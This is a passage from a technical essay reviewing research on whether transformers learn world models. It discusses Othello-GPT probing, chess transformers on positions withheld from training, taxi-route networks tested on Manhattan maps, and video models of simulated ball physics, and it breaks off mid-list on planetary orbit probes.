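| Next to one of the player's own | Yes | +0.35 |
| Next to one of the player's own | No | −0.23 |
| Where it traps opposing discs | No | −0.95 |

Linear probes recover the board state accurately in all four games, and perfectly in the last. In that game, a disc's colour depends only on its square, so every match fills in the same checkerboard in a different order. The training data contain no squares with a disc of the other colour, so they don't determine the correct response to the edit. The −0.95 is therefore not evidence that the network failed to learn the game.

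Unlike in the first two games, legal moves in the third depend on colour. There, a separately trained network that converted boards into activations reached +0.86, but only when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to a single point in the game. An edit can therefore fail because of the editing method as well as the network.

### Is a collection of local rules a world model?

Othello games last up to 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot update the board one move at a time. In 2024, interpretability researchers found evidence that it uses many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the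 move, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting a short decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the board and the latest move. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons associated with one trapping pattern. When that pattern made a move outside the centre legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore seem to do what their trees describe. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise legal moves.

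*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, partly challenges the local-rules account. One experiment kept only the neurons that seemed to apply the relevant flipping rules and replaced the others with their average activity. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than replacing all the neurons. This is mild evidence, because the experiment covered only one family of rules and the write-up says a bug is possible. The write-up also describes a less local mechanism, in which attention layers copy each disc's owner from earlier moves, with more weight on moves that flipped it.

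I think a collection of local rules can count as a world model. The definition requires the network to have and use an internal representation of the state, and the edits are good evidence that it does, however it computes that representation. The local rules are not in themselves a sign of failure. Any eight-layer network would have to check many lines at once, so even a perfect solution might look like a large set of local checks.

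A test should check whether the network can handle a pattern that was absent from training. A network with a separate rule for each pattern would fail, while one that had learned a general trapping rule would succeed. The C5 control cannot distinguish these two networks because it leaves the patterns in training.

The network may also use the board only to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks on small sets of randomly generated outputs and looked at how they extrapolated to other games. A network that relied on the board should treat two move lists alike if they lead to the same position. The networks did not do this on the new tasks, even though nearly 100% of their moves were legal.

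### More models and conflicting rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the move-prediction experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. Every model had an error rate below 0.1% when trained on all the random games, and between about 8% and 17% when trained on 2 million games. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

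The test games were the last ones in each dataset, so these scores can't distinguish a world model from interpolation any better than scores on other random splits can. Yuan and Søgaard also found that different models' activations were very similar after alignment, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. With that much random-game data, they chose illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so models' activations can evidently be very similar before the models have learned the rules.

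*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each network on a mixture of games that use the same move symbols but have different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many move sequences are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but produce different boards. Only a move that is legal in one game and not the other shows which is being played.

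The network represented both boards in nearly the same way, and a probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probe. A small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules to apply. Disabling it lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test of whether a network can tell two sets of rules apart should therefore concentrate on positions where the rules allow different moves.

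Another variant removes trapped discs from the board. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When a longer move list was legal in both games, probes recovered the standard board with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67%. The training data made standard Othello by far the more likely source of those moves, so the network may still have learned the variant.

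### Chess positions that training never contained

Games that begin with a withheld opening may still reach positions that appeared in training, only by different moves. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) instead withheld kinds of position. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 528 million chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. The network received the board directly, so the experiment tests whether it can apply the rules to a new state, not whether it can work out the state from the moves.

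They removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. These positions had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They also tested on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards crowded with knights.

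| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with withheld kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

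The network solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles completely and 54.7% of the unusual ones. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the rules in a form it could apply to new combinations of pieces.

The Chess960 starting positions are poor evidence for this conclusion. The pawns stand on their usual squares, so all 16 ordinary pawn moves are legal however the other pieces are arranged. A program that always moved the e-pawn two squares would score 100%, compared with the network's 96.5%.

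The boards crowded with knights are better evidence, because they have no pawns and look nothing like a training position. Copying a move from the most similar training position would probably fail often. But the legality of a knight's move depends mainly on the knight, its destination and the safety of its own king, so a network could get most of these moves right with separate rules for each square, as in Othello. The correct answers are determined if a piece moves the same way however many others of its type are on the board.

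The network made only four illegal moves on the unusual puzzles, and they fit this account. All four involved a pinned piece, which cannot move because it shields its king from attack. Recognising a pin requires relating at least three pieces. The puzzles included 342 positions with a pin, so the network usually managed this.

Its quality of play is harder to compare across the table. An opening position often has several good moves, so a low match rate with Stockfish's first choice does not necessarily mean bad play. Full games are more informative. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, where it fell behind the second- and third-weakest versions. Some of its skill therefore seems to depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

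On the chess site Lichess, though, its ratings were 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar openings, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games.

The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Nothing in its training data showed that capturing all the pawns could win, so weak play as Black is little evidence about how well it learned chess.

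A high legal-move rate can also obscure how many games include an illegal attempt. In Chess960 games, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal. If errors were independent, the network would attempt at least one illegal move in about 23% of games in which it made 40 moves.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in 24 smaller chess networks, which received lists of moves instead of boards. An opponent played only legal moves and tried to provoke an illegal reply. For a network trained on 10 million random games, the share of games with an illegal reply depended heavily on the opponent:

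| How the opponent chose its legal moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The move the network considered likeliest | 17.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% |

None of the 24 networks always replied with a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity also report that, in most of the networks, the board that probes recovered had no causal effect on the choice of move. However, their probes read only the last layer. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues found that edits worked in the middle layers but failed in the later ones, so the chess networks may have used a board representation in an earlier layer.

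## Taxi routes through Manhattan

Balogh and Jelasity exposed errors in chess networks by using opponents that steered games into awkward positions. Vafa and colleagues (2024) did much the same to transformers trained to give directions through Manhattan, forcing them off the routes they were generating.

The generator is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections between them. Each ride consists of an origin, a destination, fewer than 100 moves such as "north" or "southwest", and an end marker. The network never receives the map. Vafa and colleagues built three training sets:

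- 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides
- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, which would be the shortest if traffic slowed some streets at random
- 91 million random walks, whose destination is simply the place where the walk ended

No origin–destination pair appeared in both the training and test sets, so a network could not pass by recalling a whole trip, but it had seen the streets in training. In the random walks, each connection appears about 450,000 times on average. Withholding a street entirely would be unfair, because the rest of the map does not determine whether a particular one-way street exists. Similarly, the remaining entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables did not determine a withheld one.

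On new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were legal and reached the destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly 100% of the next moves the networks ranked as most likely were legal, although a typical intersection allows only two of the eight directions.

### Testing whole continuations

A network can confuse two places and still name a legal next move. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about machines with a finite number of states, says that any two states that really differ must allow different continuations. But the difference may show only after several moves. Take a map with three intersections:

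| Intersection | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | East to B |
| B | East to C |
| C | North to A, west to B |

From both A and B, a taxi can only go east. After that move, a taxi that started at A has to go east again, while one that started at B can go north or west. A network that treated B as A would get the first move right and the second one wrong.

The compression test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. For example, a taxi can reach B by going east from A or west from C, and "east, north" is a legal continuation either way. The pair fails if the network gives both moves a probability above 1% after the first route but gives "north" only 0.5% after the second. On the real map, the two routes must also be heading to the same final destination. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and a pair passed only if every move in all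 30 had a probability above 1% after the other route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

The distinction test checks whether a network distinguishes different places. The shortest continuations that are legal from B but not from A are "east, north" and "east, west". Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after a route to B and rejects after a route to A. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts only after the route to B that are actually legal from B but not from A. If the network accepts "east, north" only after the route to B, and never accepts "east, west", its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1. If it also accepts "east, south", which is illegal from B, only after the route to B, its precision drops to 1/2.

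### Scores by training set

Vafa and colleagues also tested detours by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal ones. In random detours, the replacement was chosen at random, and in adversarial detours, it was the legal move the network ranked lowest.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
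| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| With 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| With 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| With 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| With 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The low scores of the two shortest-route networks partly reflect their training data. Legal turns away from the destination hardly ever appear in those data, so a perfect predictor would give them almost no probability, and the recall measure would count this as an error. A single detour also puts the network on a route unlike any in training.

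Longer training does not seem to remove these failures. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a network trained for 30 epochs on the shortest-route data. 99.3% of its routes were valid, but it scored 0.11 on compression, and 69% of its routes succeeded with 1% detours. Training networks to predict several moves ahead raised these scores to at most 0.14 and 73%.

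The random-walk network is more puzzling because it distinguished different places almost perfectly but failed half the compression pairs. Its compression score was 1.0 when the test covered only one move, so the inconsistencies arose later in the continuations. The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller set of trials, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79, while recall stayed high at 0.97. A trained transformer can do well on the compression test, since an Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98.

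Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 routes, then fitted a map to each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a direction was illegal, it added a false street, choosing the one that made the largest number of the remaining directions legal. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes, matching the number of faulty routes to the number the network had got wrong. The map fitted to these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

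This control rules out isolated errors, but not the possibility that the network sometimes loses track of the taxi's location. After an isolated error, the remaining directions still fit the taxi's true location, so adding a short false street can often repair the route. If the network has lost track of the location, it may keep giving directions for a different place, and repairing those could take a long false street. The 6,400 trips were also unusually hard because they joined places picked at random from the whole map. On them, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the network. Maps drawn from ordinary trips also contained impossible streets, though few of those trips had invalid routes.

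### Reading the map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits, subtracted the overall average, and used the resulting direction as the intersection's code. They predicted the taxi's position on new rides by finding the code closest to the network's activations. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

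To test whether the network uses these codes, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's code from the activations and added the other's. The network then chose the correct move for the other intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the codes of random intersections. In the full experiment, the edit worked in most trials for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

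A map also has to show which intersections the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each direction, to predict the code of the intersection that a move would lead to. They trained the probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, so the probes could not succeed by memorising where each street leads. The probes predicted the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves at the held-out intersections.

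This split holds out intersections only from the probe, and the probe could still succeed by interpolating. The codes also contain geographic location, which a linear readout recovers almost perfectly. Even if the network had stored no streets, a probe could learn that "north" means a small shift up the map and pick the nearest intersection there. A baseline that guesses the next intersection from location alone would show how much of the 89.2% this explains.

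A second experiment is better evidence that the network represents streets because it relies on the network's own computation. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's code, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection's code grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network also contains a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left over 99% of moves legal but cut the arrival rate from 94% to 23% for destinations 18 to 32 moves away. A network that has learned the street map can therefore still fail a test that requires it to reach the destination.

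The same method did much worse on the shortest-route networks, reliably identifying only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Part of this may be due to the method, since a trained linear probe decoded 92% of positions in the first network while the averaged codes decoded 54%. But editing the position also worked much less often than in the random-walk networks. The reanalysis therefore gives little reason to think the shortest-route networks have a good map.

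In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on small grids. A network trained on random walks developed a map-like representation of position, while networks trained to find shortest paths relied on the list of past moves.

### How a network with a map loses its place

The random-walk network stores codes for 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations. About 244 dimensions hold 90% of the codes' variation, so the codes overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak and other activity is strong, the code for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network may output a move that is legal there but not at the true position.

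Many such mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes. The network also reads its recent positions, which can help it recover its place. In a 2025 study that also covered planetary orbits, some of the taxi study's researchers treated this kind of grouping as a sign that a network lacks the true state. Here the grouping coexists with accurate codes for individual intersections. Because of the grouping, many errors about position don't show up in a legal-move score.

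Beckmann and colleagues traced the harmful errors mainly to states where a ride has taken at least 60 moves and still needs at least 20. These make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides, but 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. Ordinary rides start a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the test rides start 32 moves away. That 5.4% of states accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the map, so the risk per state was about 24 times as high as in other states.

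Edits to the model's activity support this explanation. Beckmann and colleagues sorted nearly all the illegal moves into four types of failure. Clearing the interfering activity cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

A forced detour disturbed the position signal no more than a move the network generated itself. But the lowest-ranked legal move almost always leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly produces long, unlikely rides that are still far from the destination.

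Strengthening the correct position signal after every move helped, but only partly:

| Test | Unedited | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score on the first test, a quarter on the second and a third on the last. Either the edit is too crude, or some of the remaining failures have other causes.

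### Moving only the destination

In 146 compression pairs, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct intersection from the activations at the end of both routes every time, although 94 of the pairs failed. To find out why, they took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
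|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The routes leading up to the test were identical in every row, and the activations identified the shared intersection in 419 of 420 cases. If the network had failed to recognise that two routes met at the same place, it should have failed for nearby destinations too.

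Longer continuations give a pair more chances to fail, but length cannot explain the whole decline. The continuations in the last three rows are almost equally long, yet the score drops from 0.700 to 0.167 and the illegal-move rate rises nearly eightfold. At 9.18 illegal moves per 1,000, roughly half of all 85-move continuations would contain at least one, and a pair passes only if none of its 30 continuations does.

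A high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller random-walk network reached a compression score of 0.404 when only 1.8% of rides stayed on the map. The network gave similar continuations after both routes, but they were wrong. The compression test is therefore informative only alongside a check that the continuations are legal.

### What each study establishes

The random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan under the behavioural definition that Vafa and colleagues use, and the reanalysis does not change this. Their study also shows that near-perfect next-move accuracy can hide serious failures, and that networks trained on shortest routes perform badly with even rare detours. But their stronger conclusion, that the internal map is incoherent, does not follow for the random-walk network. The reconstructed map describes the routes the network produced, which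 depend on how well it tracks its position as well as on its internal map.

Under the definition used here, the random-walk network has a world model. The evidence is strongest for intersections and their legal moves, and somewhat weaker for where each street leads. This evidence does not show that the network navigates reliably. Two smaller random-walk networks had maps about as accurate, but on the hard trips they confused intersections only a third and a sixth as often as the larger network did. They had also trained for six passes through the data instead of one.

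Failing a compression test can be weak evidence against a map when the test takes a network into unfamiliar conditions. A network with a good map passed only 16.7% of pairs when the destination was at least 61 moves away. If that is typical of networks with maps, failing one such pair lowers the odds that a network has a map by at most 17%, even if networks without maps always fail. The same network passed all 60 pairs when the destination was 5 to 11 moves away, so a failure there would be strong evidence against a map.

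### A split within the training range

The high scores for nearby destinations do not show whether the network can handle withheld cases, because it had probably trained on many rides between those places. The original split also does not guarantee that test rides contain new states. It withholds pairs of origin and destination, but the rest of a ride depends on the current intersection and the destination. A training ride that began elsewhere could have passed through the same intersection on the way to the same destination.

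A better split would withhold pairs of current intersection and destination:

1. Count how often each combination of moves taken and moves remaining occurs in training, and choose test cases only from common combinations.
2. Pick some intersection–destination pairs within that range, and remove every training ride that passes through the intersection on the way to that destination.
3. Keep other rides through the same streets, so that the training data still show which moves are legal there.
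4. Run the compression, distinction and detour tests on the withheld pairs, and end each test before the ride leaves the common range.

If streets do not depend on where the taxi is going, rides to other destinations determine the legal moves for the withheld pairs of intersection and destination. A network that stored separate directions for each destination would have none for these pairs. A network that reused legal moves from rides to other destinations could pass, but most of what there is to learn about an arbitrary street map is a correct list of streets that applies to every destination. Test intersections should also have different legal moves from the places the network is most likely to confuse them with, so that the test can detect a mix-up.

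Existing work comes close to parts of this design. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained the two smaller random-walk networks, an ordinary transformer and one that also learned to predict its own next internal state. They tested both only on trips whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, so that failures of long-range planning would not look like errors in the map. The networks scored 0.65 and 0.71 on compression, respectively. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test, without this limit, on networks that Teoh and colleagues had released, the scores were 0.52 and 0.56. The limit probably accounts for much of the difference, but 50 moves is still far above the training median of 9.

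Other experiments separate the effect of distance from the effect of a changed map. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a network on 4-by-4 grids and tested it on larger ones. It found 78% of paths between opposite edges, which were no longer than those in training, but only 28.6% of paths that exceeded the training distance. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a way to change distance alone. The researchers placed small training mazes inside 10-by-10 maps, so they could move the goal farther away in testing without changing the map size.

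The same approach would work for the taxi networks. Researchers could repeat the familiar-range test with the same withheld intersections but more distant destinations, then retrain the network with many more long rides that are still far from their destination. If the retrained network passed the harder test with the test destinations still withheld, unfamiliar conditions would have caused the original failures. If it still failed that test but passed with nearby destinations, the cause would more likely be a limit on how reliably it can track its position over a long ride.

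## Simulated physics: moving balls and planetary orbits

Unlike the intersections on a street map, which are fixed in number, the speed or size of a ball can take any value in a range, so a researcher can withhold values beyond the training range, a gap in the middle of it, or particular combinations of values. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested all three with networks that generate videos of simulated objects.

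Kang and colleagues' simplest videos show one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, or one ball moving sideways while it falls. Each network receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the rest. They trained the networks from scratch, so they knew which motions the training data contained. The one pretrained part, which compresses and restores the frames, preserved the balls' speeds almost perfectly.

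### Speeds beyond the training range

In training, speeds ranged from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. The out-of-range tests used speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, or both. A program located the balls in each generated frame and compared their speeds with the correct ones. These are the results for constant-speed motion, from a network with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos:

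| Videos | Average speed error |
|---|---|
| Correct videos, which show the measuring program's own error | 0.010 |
| Generated, within the training ranges | 0.012 |
| Generated, outside the training ranges | 0.427 |

More data did not reliably help. As the training set for a smaller network grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million, its out-of-range error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Giving the network the initial state as numbers, in addition to the frames, slightly increased out-of-range errors in the collision task, so misreading the speeds was probably not the problem.

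The training videos determine the correct answers if the same law holds at every speed. But they also fit a law that applies only at speeds between 1 and 4, and in real physics a law can change outside the observed range. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, gives the example of Newton's formula for kinetic energy, which works well at ordinary speeds but fails near the speed of light. Still, a law that suddenly changed at a speed of 4 would be strange to infer from these videos.

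A model that always used the nearest training speed would fail this test. If the three kinds of out-of-range test are equally common and the speeds are spread evenly, its average error would be about 0.68. The network's error of 0.427 is lower, which suggests that it partly followed the speed in the first frames.

But a very simple rule would pass. At constant speed, the next position is twice the current position minus the previous one, so a ball at 2.0 and then 2.6 moves to 3.2. Linear regression on two positions would learn this rule from the training data and apply it correctly at any speed. The rule is the complete law of motion in this task, so a network has nothing more to learn about how the ball moves.

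The rule may be harder for a transformer to learn than it seems. An attention layer averages its inputs using positive weights that add up to one, so combining two past positions gives a point between them, but the ball's next position lies beyond both. Liu found in *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion* that a single attention layer could still approximate the rule by varying the weights with the ball's position, but only over a limited range. This might help explain failures at new speeds, although a full transformer also has feed-forward layers, which can represent the rule easily.

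A later model shows that the failure is avoidable. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a video model designed to learn how a compressed internal state changes over time. It used the same simulator and compared the model with a network of the kind Kang and colleagues had trained. These are the errors in the balls' positions:

| Model | Constant speed, in range | Constant speed, out of range | Collision, in range | Collision, out of range |
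|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| New model | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.078 |

The training videos therefore contain enough information for a model with a suitable architecture to extrapolate. As with the looped networks that combined separate facts, the architecture builds in part of the assumption that the test depends on. Here, the assumption is that one law of change applies everywhere.

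### Gaps in the middle of the range

Kang and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the training range. In one experiment, the training speeds were 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, and the test used the speeds in between. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges. When the gap was narrower, most of the generated speeds were correct. Putting some of the missing speeds back also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

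The failure in the wide gap shows that the network had learned neither the law nor a linear trend, because a straight line through the two training groups gives the correct speed everywhere between them. The success in the narrow gap is much less informative, since copying the nearest training speed would also be nearly right there.

For collisions, they removed squares from the table of the two balls' starting velocities, much as Hu and colleagues removed squares from addition tables. The video network did well on squares surrounded by training velocities and badly on velocities outside the surrounded area. This result is better than GPT-2's on addition, but it does not show that the network had learned the law of collisions. If the balls have masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$, the first ball's velocity after the collision is

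$$v_1' = \frac{(m_1 - m_2)\,v_1 + 2m_2\,v_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

For any fixed pair of masses, this is a linear function of the two starting velocities, so averaging across a missing square gives exactly the right answer at its center, as it does for ordinary addition. Interpolation may also have been easier for the video network than for GPT-2, because similar speeds produce similar frames, whereas GPT-2 received numbers as symbols.

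Many physical quantities change smoothly, so interpolation will usually work across a small enough gap in the training data. A gap test for a continuous variable is more useful if the outcome changes abruptly inside the gap. For example, a designer could withhold the range of speeds in which a ball goes from falling short of a ledge to landing on it. The training data would have to include balls missing and hitting ledges in other arrangements, so that it determined the correct outcome.

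### Which videos count as similar

Kang and colleagues conclude that their networks imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law. In one experiment, they trained on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested on slower ones. When every training ball moved right, the slow balls kept moving right but were usually too fast. When training also included mirrored videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the first three frames. They suggest this happened because the mirrored videos were the closest match.

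Copying the nearest training velocity can't explain the reversals. A ball moving right at speed 1 differs by 1.5 from a training ball moving right at 2.5, but by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5, so a model that interpolated this way would never reverse it. A model that interpolated by choosing among training examples at random, with closer ones more likely, would reverse it occasionally.

To find out which features determine the match, Kang and colleagues trained networks on videos in which two features always went together. For example, every red object was a ball and every blue object was a square. They then started a video with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed shape, so the blue ball became a square. Similar experiments with the other pairs of features showed that the networks tended to preserve colour over size, size over velocity,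 and velocity over shape.

These tests measure which of two rules a network follows when both fit the training data. "Objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are squares" are both true of every training video, so the training data did not rule out the changes. The first rule seems obvious to people, who have seen objects of many colours keep their shape, but this network had seen only two kinds of object. In a control with only red balls, the networks predicted even extreme sizes and speeds accurately, so the conflict between features caused the changes.

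The order also depends on the shapes. When Kang and colleagues used rings instead of squares, a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. They suggest that the network tends to make changes that affect few pixels. Turning a square into a ball changes only the corners, while recolouring it changes almost every pixel. Turning a ring into a ball also requires filling the hole. This explanation defines similarity by pixel difference, so one could test it with an interpolation baseline that copies the training video whose pixels differ least.

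### New combinations of objects

The third split used more complicated scenes, in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four come from a set of eight types, including jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 combinations, called templates. Kang and colleagues reserved 10 templates for testing and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

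Each test template closely resembles at least seven templates in the full training set, sharing three of its four objects with each. Replacing one of a template's four objects with one of the four unused types gives 4 × 4 = 16 such templates, and at most nine of these can be among the other test templates. If the test templates were chosen at random, the average number in the training set would be about 14.

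| Training templates | Training videos | Expected close relatives per test template | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 1.4 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 7 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 14 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the fall from 67% to 10% to the wider range of combinations. This is plausible, but each template came with 100,000 videos, so the total number of videos also rose tenfold. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the network with six templates trained on each video ten times as often. That could have made it more likely to memorise details of those templates.

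A fairer comparison would train one network on 6 templates with 100,000 videos each and another on 60 templates with 10,000 each. Both would have 600,000 videos and the same number of repetitions. If the second network still did much better on new templates, the variety of combinations would be the likely cause.

Even that comparison would not distinguish learning general laws from interpolating between similar templates, because the number of close relatives would still rise from about 1.4 to 14. The six-template set already included every pair of objects, so all three networks had evidence of how any two types interact. The larger sets mainly added groups of three and four objects like those in the test.

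A stricter split would withhold every template that contains a particular pair of objects, such as the jar and the standing stick. This would remove 15 templates and leave 55 for training. The remaining videos would still show the jar and the stick each colliding with other objects. Those videos would be enough to determine how the two collide with each other if all the objects follow the same laws of motion and the videos reveal their weights and shapes. A network that had learned only what happens between particular pairs would have no example of this pair to use.

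Judging by plausibility also makes the scores harder to interpret. The judges gave first impressions without comparing the speeds with the correct ones, so a video that looked natural but had the wrong physics could pass. Many of the implausible videos showed objects vanishing or rigid bars breaking, so the drop to 10% may partly reflect better drawing.

### Tests of ready-made video generators

In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured this last kind of error in three pretrained video generators. They asked for particular values of gravity, bounciness and other quantities, then calculated the values from the motion in the generated videos. They compared two possible explanations for errors. A generator might use the nearest value that is common in training videos, or it might always use one default, such as Earth's gravity.

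Neither explanation fitted. In two of the three generators, the physics depended mainly on the random noise that each video started from. When one generator was asked for gravity values between 5 and 15 metres per second squared, the measured gravity differed between starting noises but stayed nearly the same across requests that used the same noise. Averaging over many videos would hide this pattern and make the results look like random errors around a single default.

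This shows why a test of interpolation should report results separately for each starting noise. The two accounts that *PhysWeep* rejected both assume that the output depends only on the requested value. The networks in the ball study may have behaved differently, though. *PhysWeep* used plain synthetic shapes, which were probably rare in these generators' training data, and many of the generated videos had no measurable motion.

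*The Flip Test* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. Only two of 11 video models did better than chance, and a common failure was to generate the same future for both frames. A model that does this never solves a pair, because it always gets one of the two frames wrong, whereas a model that guesses separately for each frame sometimes gets both right.

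Pairs like these make similarity misleading, as Gray's XOR task does, and a designer who knows the training set could use them. But the difference between the frames has to be visible. Kang and colleagues found cases in which a ball's diameter was so close to the width of a gap that the pixels did not show whether it would fit. In those cases, the network's input did not determine the correct outcome, however much physics the network had learned.

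### Accurate orbits and a test of extrapolation

The ball-video experiments hold out values that the generator could have produced in training. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues used a random split but then changed the task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system with up to ten planets. On held-out solar systems, the model's squared error in predicting positions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet does not move.

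A network could predict orbits this well either by calculating gravity or by continuing familiar curves. To find out which it does, Vafa and colleagues used the same fine-tuning method as in their Othello experiment. They call this method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read a variable from the activations.

The method is easiest to follow in one of their simpler tasks, in which a counter moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each move takes it left, takes it right or leaves it in place. "Right, stay" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The probe works as follows:

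1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
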